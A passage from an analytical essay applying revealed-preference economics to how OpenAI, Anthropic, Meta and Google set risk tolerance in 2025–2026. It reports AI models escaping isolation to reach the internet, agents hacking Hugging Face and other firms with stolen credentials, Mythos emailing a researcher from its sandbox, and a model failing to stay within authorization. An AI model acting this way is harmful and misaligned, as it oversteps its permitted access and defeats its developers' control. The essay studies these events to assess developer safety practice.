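| No stable rule | Anything | Anything | Anything | Anything |

When safety methods improve, a developer under either cap can build something more capable within the same limit, while a developer with a capability target keeps to its schedule. A developer that follows a trade-off rule speeds up, because each step forward adds less risk for the same benefit. Its total risk may rise, fall or stay level, as in Trammell's model.

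A higher risk estimate slows a developer that follows a cap or a trade-off rule, but by different amounts. Suppose a developer's estimate of the danger of its next model doubles from 4% to 8%, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival would build an equivalent model if it held back. A 5% cap on total risk now rules out the model. The risk added by building the model has risen only from 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, so a 5-point cap on added risk still allows it. A developer with a capability target continues and accepts the higher risk.

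A rival's advance affects the two caps differently. Suppose the developer's own model carries a 20% risk, and q, the independent risk from rivals' models, rises from 10% to 30%. The total risk if the developer goes ahead, r, then rises from 28% to 44%, so a cap on r gives the developer no more room and may give it less. But the risk the developer adds falls from 18 points to 14, because rivals' models are now more dangerous, so a cap on added risk gives it more room.

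When a rival advances, a developer that wants to stay three months ahead speeds up, while one that wants a certain capability by a certain date does not. A developer that weighs benefit against risk usually has reason to speed up too, because releasing another model now adds less risk. It does not if the rival has taken so many customers that the benefit of another model has fallen more than the risk has.

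The benefit, b, does not appear in either cap or in a capability target, so only a developer with a trade-off rule has a reason to speed up when the prize grows, and even that developer may not. In Trammell's model, a developer that saw no value in a world without its system ignored a larger prize, and one whose existing products became more valuable grew more cautious. A larger prize can also help any developer raise money for chips, so an analyst would have to check that a chip shortage had not been holding the developer back.

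Three kinds of change are enough to separate the five rules. If bad news about risk slows a developer, it has a cap or a trade-off rule. If such a developer doesn't speed up when a rival advances, it probably has a cap on total risk. If it does speed up, its response to a larger prize shows whether it has a trade-off rule or a cap on added risk. A developer that ignores bad news about risk has a capability target, and its response to a rival's advance shows which kind.

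### Events that change one thing at a time

To use an event this way, an analyst needs an exclusion restriction like the one Rambachan assumed for judges. The event must change only one of the four things, and few real events meet that condition.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 came close to changing only the company's estimate of r. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network service, got past its isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The escape gave OpenAI a reason to raise its estimate of r, but it did not immediately improve the company's safety methods, advance a rival or enlarge the prize.

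Even this event is imperfect evidence. Governments and the press were already watching OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI had a reason to stop regardless of what it believed about the risk. The stop also lasted only 11 days, and a developer with a capability target could stop for that long and still reach it on time if its schedule had any slack.

More often, several things change together. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and said that this required stronger safeguards. A higher estimate of the danger should slow a developer with a cap on risk, and better safeguards should speed it up. If the two effects cancel out, it releases the model on time, as a developer with a capability target would. Safeguards can also slow a developer directly. Constantin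 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

Several things also happened at once at Anthropic in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company listed its shares, announced the delay to its next model and learned from METR that its models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay. METR's finding might have raised Anthropic's estimate of r, while the listing gave the company more money and a larger audience. The delay also let the company fix more than 18,000 security issues, which would lower r. An analyst could not assign the delay to any one column of the table.

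A rival's advance is rarely a clean test either, because the rival's model takes customers and shows other developers what is possible, as well as raising q. A rival's pause might be more useful, since it lowers q without revealing any new technique. But OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in the autumn of 2026 for their own reasons, so neither company's behaviour shows how it would respond to the other's pause.

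Some responses are also neither faster nor slower. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for the previous version. The rating describes what the model can do, so OpenAI may have accepted more risk than before or offset the extra danger by restricting access.

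### A pair of choices that no stable rule fits

An analyst can test for incoherence without waiting for a clean event by looking for a pair of decisions in which the developer accepted one option but refused another that had less risk and more benefit.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| r | 8% | 6% |
| q | 5% | 4% |
| Added risk (r − q) | 3 points | 2 points |
| b | 4% | 5% |
| Decision | go | hold |

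Model B is better in every respect, so no cap or trade-off rule that allows A would refuse B.

The test is easier to apply than estimating a tolerance because it needs only the order of the risks and benefits. An outsider may not know whether r was 8% or 0.08% and still be confident that a smaller version of a model, released in the same month with the same safeguards, was less dangerous. If the analyst has only ranges, they must not overlap. If A's added risk had been between 2 and 6 points and B's between 1 and 3, B might have been the more dangerous model.

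The order must also be the one the developer believed at the time, even if its tests were wrong.

A failed test has other innocent explanations. A developer with a capability target might need A to stay on schedule and have no use for B. Another might have withheld B because of a lawsuit, in which case b was lower than the analyst thought. And a company can fail the test even if each of its internal groups is consistent, because the groups vote in a different order each time.

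### Measuring the size of a violation

Most people's choices are somewhat inconsistent, so economists also measure how inconsistent they are. Their standard test checks purchases against the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. GARP forbids her from also revealing the opposite preference, either directly or through a chain of other purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases fit some stable set of preferences if and only if they satisfy GARP.

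Consider an invented developer that buys units of capability and units of safety work at prices that change from one quarter to the next.

| Quarter | Price per unit of capability | Price per unit of safety | Units bought (capability, safety) | Total cost | Cost of the other quarter's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | $2 million | $1 million | 40, 20 | $100 million | $72 million |
| Summer | $1 million | $2 million | 20, 32 | $84 million | $80 million |

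In spring, the developer could have made the summer purchase for $72 million, so it revealed a preference for the spring one. In summer, it could have made the spring purchase for $80 million, but it paid $84 million for the summer one. No stable preference for capability and safety fits both choices.

Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction, e, by which an analyst can multiply every budget and find no contradiction left. Here e is 80 ÷ 84, or about 0.95, while a perfectly consistent buyer would score 1. Multiplying by e reduces the summer budget to $80 million, at which point the developer's choice no longer shows that it preferred the summer purchase to the spring one. One interpretation is that the developer wasted up to 5% of its budget.

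Afriat's index gives one number for the whole record. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) describes a version that scores each choice separately, based on the smallest adjustments that remove the contradictions. In the example, spring scores 1 and summer scores 0.95, so an analyst would know to look more closely at the summer decision.

Varian applied his index to 38 long-term patients at a state hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes and candy. Over seven weeks, the staff doubled or halved various prices. Nine patients violated GARP, but only five of the 266 weekly choices scored below 0.95, and the worst scored 0.81. Varian suggests a threshold of 0.95, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", and it has no deeper justification.

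These scores can miss violations. Murphy and Banerjee show that Afriat's index can equal 1 even when the choices break the axioms, and that such cases made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds a trade-off between the common measures. Afriat's and Varian's indices change smoothly with the data but can miss a violation. Houtman and Maks's index, which is based on the largest set of choices consistent with one another, detects every violation but can jump after a tiny change in the data.

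Go and hold decisions have no market prices, but an analyst could score them in a similar way by asking how far the risk estimates would have to change to remove the contradiction. Cutting model A's added risk by a third, from 3 points to 2, would make it equal to model B's. B would still offer more benefit, so the cut would have to be slightly larger, by an amount that depends on how the developer trades benefit against risk. An outsider whose estimates of r could be wrong by a factor of 100 would learn nothing from a violation this small. The score is useful only when the outsider is much more certain about which model is riskier than about how large either risk is.

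### Which sequences changing beliefs can explain

Developers often explain a change of course by saying that they learned something. Economists have studied how much behaviour this explanation can cover.

An explanation based on a developer's beliefs can fit any decision if nothing limits what the developer believes about the evidence. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) proves a similar result for laboratory experiments in which people receive information and update their beliefs. If the researcher makes no assumption about how people understand the experiment, any behaviour fits correct updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or a refusal to change one's mind. Similarly, a developer that sped up after a model escaped could say that catching the escape proved its monitoring works.

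Shmaya and Yariv also show that the theory becomes testable when experimenters limit what people can believe about the information, for instance by generating it in front of them. A developer could limit itself in the same way by writing down, before a test, which results would count as bad news.

de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, assume that the analyst knows the payoffs but nothing about what the decision-maker knew. In one of their examples, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. The project returns 4 if conditions turn out to be good and nothing otherwise, and only if the executive invests both times. An executive who invests once and pulls back loses 1 whatever the conditions, so never investing would always have been better.

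The choice still makes sense if the executive heard good news before the first round and bad news before the second. If she had skipped the investment, she would have missed the gain of 2 in the cases where the news stayed good. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that learning fails to explain a sequence of choices only if a single alternative plan would have improved on that sequence in every possible state of the world, without making any other sequence worse. At each step, the plan may depend only on the choices the person has already made, because she cannot act on news she hasn't received yet.

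A developer that trains a model and then shelves it is in the executive's position, so one shelved model cannot show that the developer is irrational, but a large number of them could. Suppose a share f of executives invest and then pull back, losing 1 each, and the rest gain at most 2 each. The average payoff is then at most 2(1 − f) − f, which is negative when f is above two-thirds, and nobody would start the project on those terms. With these payoffs, an analyst who saw more than two-thirds of a large group pull back could reject the claim that they were all learning and choosing sensibly.

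In another example, a firm must bet on one of two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can wait, perhaps to learn which is right, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a fraction, δ. Tossing a coin now earns 4 on average, whichever technology is right, while waiting earns at most 5δ. If δ is below 0.8, no information could justify waiting. So if a sensible firm waits, an analyst who knows nothing else about its beliefs can infer that it expected waiting to reduce its payoff by no more than 20%.

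A similar calculation for an AI developer's delay would put an upper limit on how much the developer expected to lose by delaying. But it would require knowing the developer's payoffs, and outsiders do not know how it values a catastrophe. De Oliveira and Lamba also prove that the more a decision-maker dislikes risk, the more sequences of decisions learning can explain. Learning can therefore explain more changes of course by a developer that greatly fears catastrophe.

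De Oliveira and Lamba's main result assumes that the news a decision-maker receives does not depend on their actions, but an AI developer learns about a model largely by training it. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, prove a similar result in a more general setting. De Oliveira and Lamba credit that paper with extending their result to information that depends on earlier actions.

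Comparing two developers can distinguish explanations that one developer's record cannot. Deb and Renou (2021) study several people who choose between two options using the same information, each with a fixed threshold. Their model is contradicted only when two people switch in opposite directions. Suppose that in March OpenAI releases a model and Anthropic withholds an equivalent one, and in June they do the opposite. Under the model, the shared estimate of risk must have risen to explain OpenAI's choices and fallen to explain Anthropic's. An analyst can detect this contradiction from two dates without knowing either company's threshold.

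The result depends on shared information. Deb and Renou show that if each developer has private evidence, the model can explain any pattern of decisions. They also show that if people agree on whether each piece of news is good or bad but disagree on how strong it is, the model is testable when the underlying facts stay the same, but not when they can change between decisions. Each new AI model changes the facts, so the comparison would work best for a danger that both companies face at the same time, using evidence that an outside evaluator gave to both.

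### When a threshold moves

Developers sometimes rewrite a safety rule just as a model is about to reach the rule's limit. A developer that does this may have learned that the old threshold was in the wrong place. It may follow a trade-off rule and have decided that the benefit now justifies more risk. Or it may be rationalising a decision it had already made to go ahead.

The timing of threshold revisions does little to tell the explanations apart, and other evidence is more useful. Developers rarely study a limit closely until a model approaches it, so even a developer that is honestly learning will tend to revise its thresholds late.

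| Reading | The developer's estimate of risk | Direction of its changes over time | How it treats the next similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Changed before the rule did, because of evidence it can name | Sometimes stricter, sometimes looser | Applies the new threshold even when that is costly |
| Trade-off rule | Need not have changed | Looser when benefits grow, stricter when they shrink | Accepts the same risk only for a similar benefit |
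| Rationalisation | Changed after the decision, or not at all | Looser whenever the old rule would have been costly | Finds another reason if the new threshold also binds |

A series of changes that all loosen a developer's rules can be strong evidence that it is rationalising. If learning is equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, the chance that five changes in a row all loosen it is 1 in 32, whereas a developer that always rationalises would loosen it every time. However, a developer may have set its first thresholds with a wide safety margin, planning to narrow the margin as its tests improved. It could then have good reasons to loosen several rules in a row, but it should have stated that plan when it set the thresholds.

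Constantin reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical anyway, so it did not use the rewrite to avoid the label, as a sceptic might have suspected from the timing.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its amended share filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, "based on what we expect from future models". In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic had said that this model had probably not met the threshold. An early declaration is evidence against rationalisation only if it burdens the company, for example by triggering safeguards it could otherwise have postponed.

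Dated records make the explanations easier to tell apart. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal, set on 19 February 2026, was to build an internal system as good at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October and removed it on 19 October. Because the original wording is still public, readers can check whether Anthropic met that goal or an easier one, although Anthropic itself judged the result. The archive would be more useful for inferring risk tolerance if it also recorded an estimate of r with each update.

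The record must also include cases where a developer did not put safety first. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Thezvi replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. Both statements can be true of a developer with a trade-off rule, which accepts losses for safety when they are small, or of a developer with no rule. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how much the developer stood to lose in each case.

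### How many decisions a test would need

A short record can look consistent by luck. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007), Choi, Fisman and colleagues had 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley each make 50 choices about how to divide tokens between two accounts, one of which would be picked at random to pay out. To see how demanding their test of consistency was, they simulated 25,000 people who chose at random.

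| Number of choices | Random choosers with no violation | Random choosers scoring above 0.95 on Afriat's index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

With ten choices, more than a third of the people choosing at random would pass Varian's threshold.

The same question has an exact answer for the test that compared models A and B. Suppose a developer tosses a coin for every model, the models' risks and benefits vary independently, and an analyst can rank them all correctly. The chance that n decisions contain no violation is then the sum, for every k from 0 to n, of C(n, k) ÷ k!, divided by 2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k models out of n. This gives 40% for five decisions, 6% for ten and 0.07% for twenty. The chance first falls below 5% at eleven decisions.

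Real models are harder to compare because the more capable ones tend to be both riskier and more beneficial, and either choice between two such models can be coherent. In the coin-tossing example, half of all pairs have one model that is better on both counts, and 11 decisions produce about seven violations on average. If only one pair in ten had such a model, it would take about 24 decisions to produce seven violations. If risk and benefit always rose together, no number of decisions would reveal any incoherence.

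Finding out which rule a consistent developer follows would take a similar number of events. The analyst needs to see how it responds to bad news about risk, to a rival's advance and to a larger prize. Suppose each clean event gives the right reading 80% of the time, because other influences sometimes hide the response. With one event of each kind, the analyst would get all three readings right only 51% of the time (0.8³). Taking the majority reading from seven events of each kind, 21 in total, would raise this to about 90%. At four clean events a year, collecting them would take more than five years, and the developer would have to follow the same rule throughout.

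## Training and release decisions of 2025 and 2026 put to the tests

Anyone applying these tests to real companies works from an incomplete list of decisions, because developers choose which delays and shelved models to disclose.

### Which decisions become public

In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release. It did not say how many, or whether it had dropped any because they were dangerous.

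Suppose a developer trains ten models. It releases four, announces that it is withholding one on safety grounds, and drops the other five without saying so. An outsider sees one safety hold in five decisions, or 20%. The true share could be anywhere from 10%, if the developer dropped all five because they were weak, to 60%, if it dropped all five because they were dangerous.

Developers also choose when to disclose a hold. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, long after Anthropic's first Claude model went on sale, Amodei said the company had delayed that model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Anthropic mentioned its 2026 pretraining delay to investors five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public. Developers can take longer to disclose embarrassing news. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google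 disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Outsiders don't know whether undisclosed holds make a developer look bolder than it is by more than selective publicity makes it look careful.

Holding back a release may also leave much of the risk in place. In November, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports their claim that the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. The insiders disagreed about whether the companies should keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

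Withholding a model keeps it from criminals but does not stop it from escaping its developer's control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. A developer's training decisions are therefore better evidence than its release decisions of how much risk of losing control it accepts, but outsiders see training decisions least.

### OpenAI's seven decisions

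In the table, "a loose schedule" means a capability target with dates that leave room for a short delay.

| Date | What had changed | What OpenAI did | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Some expert testers said a model's behaviour felt "off" | Released it | Any rule, if OpenAI thought the danger small |
| July 2025 | A model whose weights OpenAI meant to publish was nearly ready | Delayed it for more safety tests | Cap, trade-off rule, loose schedule |
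| August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | Paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run until 28 August | Cap, trade-off rule, loose schedule |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and added safeguards; Anthropic had launched new models | Released GPT-6 Astra in stages | Any rule |
| 20 September 2026 | A model in training reached the internet | Stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days | Cap, trade-off rule, loose schedule |
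| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its instructions; Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 | Shelved it | Cap, trade-off rule; a target relative to rivals fits poorly |
| 17 November 2026 | New safety reviews; training cut off from the internet; Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Any rule |

The 2025 decisions came as industry experts complained that developers were taking more shortcuts in safety testing to stay competitive, according to *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a CNBC report on NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI later called its April release "the wrong call". Three months after that release, it chose caution when Altman postponed the open-weight model, which OpenAI released in August.

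OpenAI may have become more careful between the two decisions, but a fixed limit on risk could also explain both. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so a model of the same ability is more dangerous when its weights are public. A developer could therefore release the hosted model and delay the open-weight one without changing its limit. The April fault also concerned the model's manner, not a catastrophic danger, so that release shows how OpenAI weighed a vague warning against a launch date but little about its tolerance for catastrophe.

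The August pause is better evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes it to the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. The company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completed tasks) on models it intended to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also paused work in which models could run code or use tools that reach the internet, and let each project resume only after a separate check. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research.

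In OpenAI's favour, the models that attacked Hugging Face did not include Astra, as Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* notes. The company treated their behaviour as evidence about other models, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted to keep to its schedule. However, it kept running smaller training jobs, and *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced that it was on hold. OpenAI had also said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). That makes the pause look more like a repair than a decision about whether to go ahead.

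On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical rating for Astra. By the first release on 3 September, the news about Astra's abilities had got worse, but the safeguards had improved. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that OpenAI concluded the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". If that was right, the residual risk may have stayed about the same while capability rose, as it would under a risk target. OpenAI's statement is not enough to test this, because "sufficiently" does not specify a level of risk.

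The staged release also has a commercial explanation. OpenAI offered Astra to some cybersecurity customers first and then to other paying customers, but not to users on the free or cheapest plans. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that within days OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. At the same time, Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with rival companies. A developer that cannot serve more customers gives up less by slowing down, so its willingness to slow down is weaker evidence of fear.

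The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September is the hardest OpenAI decision to explain as ordinary business, because the model was close to release and Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 six days earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". That fault could lead to loss of control in a more capable system.

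But the company also complained about how the model reported its work to users, a flaw any customer would dislike. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so OpenAI lost only the revenue that the newer version would have added. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its predecessor's prices, which suggests that OpenAI also released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Releasing the less capable model and holding back the more capable one is consistent with either a cap or a trade-off rule.

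Fifty days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian report, says OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. So OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra did not reflect a fixed limit on capability.

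OpenAI published its account of how it manages such risks the next day. The account cites the training pauses and the shelved model as examples of pacing, and describes two new requirements: safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments. A charitable reading is that OpenAI found a weakness, stopped, fixed it and resumed. A sceptic could reply that the company chose the examples, judged the evidence and published the account a day after the launch it was meant to justify.

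Both readings also fit the release dates. OpenAI took 75 days to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, despite an 11-day stop and a scrapped version, and Anthropic took 69 days to get from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's holds so left no visible gap in its schedule, and a company with a capability target and a loose schedule would have produced the same dates.

### Anthropic's decisions

In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised Anthropic over the release of Claude Opus 4. It quoted a safety researcher at a leading AI company, who had said in February 2024 that voluntary governance works only until companies get close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure takes over. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 partly supports that prediction. In February the company dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, but its most costly known holds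 came later that year.

| Date in 2026 | What had changed | What Anthropic did | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models | Withheld it from the public; gave it to more than 40 organisations from April | Cap, trade-off rule; a target relative to rivals fits if the lead was large |
| August | Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations | Said that no pause was required, then paused some riskier training | Cap, trade-off rule, loose schedule |
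| 1 September | New models were ready | Released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Any rule |
| 12 to 22 September | Amodei concluded that AI was advancing drastically faster | Called for a slowdown, then released Opus 5.5 | Cap on added risk, trade-off rule, capability target |
| 9 November | New versions were ready | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Any rule |
| Announced 30 November | A stricter safety standard; faster development; a share listing | Held general release of new frontier models and delayed pretraining | Cap, trade-off rule, loose schedule |

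**Mythos.** Anthropic's researchers asked an early version of Mythos to try to break out of its isolated test environment and send a message to a colleague, Sam Bowman. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that Bowman received the email. According to the model's system card, quoted by Gizmodo, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities".

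Gizmodo calls the warnings "de facto" advertising and points out that in 2019, when Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic worked at OpenAI, that company described its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release. But publicity does not require a four-month hold, and if Amodei is right that the hold lost Anthropic much of its lead, the company gave up a lot for publicity.

Anthropic's forecast about its rivals also bears on q. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Graham, speaking for the company in April, expected other developers to release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Anthropic ended the hold in June, so if it still believed the forecast, it had some reason other than rivals catching up. It may have thought that its safeguards had improved or that defenders had had enough time, or it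 may simply have wanted to start selling the model. These reasons imply very different risk tolerances, and Anthropic has not published the estimates that would show which one applied.

Amodei wrote in a September essay that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

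The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* had already complained in June that both companies issued warnings and then released bigger models. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some responses to the September essay called it marketing before a share sale, while others called it far too timid. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not as a halt. The only step he promised to take unilaterally was to admit embedded evaluators, which does not slow anything down. Opus 5.5 was also probably nearly finished when he wrote the essay.

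His argument still gives evidence about the rule he follows. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Now he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. He thinks the case for holding depends on what a developer can do with the time. Someone weighing costs against benefits would consider this, but someone applying a cap or a capability target would not.

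**Anthropic's November pauses.** By 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January because it now required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied by January.

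One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The strongest evidence against a fake is that Anthropic reassigned its staff. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A company can announce a later date without slowing its work, but researchers who are securing model weights are not making the next model more capable.

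The release hold is harder to assess. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, but that Anthropic had kept updating its top models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic decides which models count as new and which as updates. Without knowing how capable the withheld models are, an outsider cannot tell how much revenue the company gave up.

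The delay need not mean that Anthropic thought its own models had become more dangerous. The commenter RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic may worry less about Chinese competitors because US companies have made it harder for them to copy American models by training on the models' answers. OpenAI had also lost time that autumn. Under a cap on added risk, a fall in q is enough to slow a developer down, even if r and the developer's tolerance stay the same.

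He also illustrates Anthropic's reasoning with about an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. That makes r 20% and q 40%, so stopping for good would add 20 percentage points of risk. A six-week delay could still make sense to someone with those beliefs if it lowered r by more than it raised the risk by helping a less careful rival get ahead. The figures are the commenter's own, but they show how a company can sincerely fear catastrophe, delay a model and still refuse to stop.

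Amodei's reasons for refusing to pause concern all three unseen quantities. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first (q), that AI has great benefits (b), and that he believes it can be built safely (r). thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would help show how much his refusal depends on rivals, because a pause that included everyone would remove most of the risk behind q.

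**The pace of development.** A few weeks before the November essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WPXI. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, or about 1.8 times as much as a full year did before. Anthropic would have to pause for half the year to return to the old pace by pausing alone.

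This calculation overstates the effect of the delay, because only pretraining was delayed. It also leaves out safety research. If AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's safety research too, the company could develop models twice as fast and still meet a fixed risk target. METR's figure would be evidence against such a target only if combined with a similar estimate for safety research.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as experimental. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1, so the voluntary wait is about a fifth of that release cycle, and the proposed legal one is between 87%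 and 130% of it. Anthropic could have chosen a rule it would hardly notice, but a developer that wanted to limit added risk might also wait longer only when its rivals had to do the same, as the company's safety policy suggests.

### Similar incidents at four companies

In the summer and autumn of 2026, four developers disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had hacked outside organisations, which created something close to a natural experiment.

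| Company | Incident | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents hacked Hugging Face in July, using stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw | Paused some training; held its largest run |
| Anthropic | Models hacked three organisations, as a review of 141,000 test runs showed in July | Said that no pause was required; later paused some riskier training |
| Meta | A misconfigured test let Muse reach the internet and hack a company; disclosed in August | Delayed a Muse launch |
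| Google | Gemini hacked three companies in May; disclosed in September | Continued to release models |

If the companies had learned the same thing about the danger, their different responses would reflect different tolerances or rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treats August as a reversal of roles. OpenAI was slowing Astra, while Anthropic, which usually sounded more cautious, said that it did not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The contrast narrowed on 31 August, when Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

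Sources also differ on Meta's conduct. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta with OpenAI in August. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had also held back a model, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay when suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

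Google's record fits a capability target better than the others do. It rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. But Google could reasonably have found its own incident less alarming than OpenAI's, because Gemini got in by guessing passwords or finding them in a public repository, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together and used a flaw that nobody knew about. A quiet pause could also have stayed secret, as the May hacks did for about four months.

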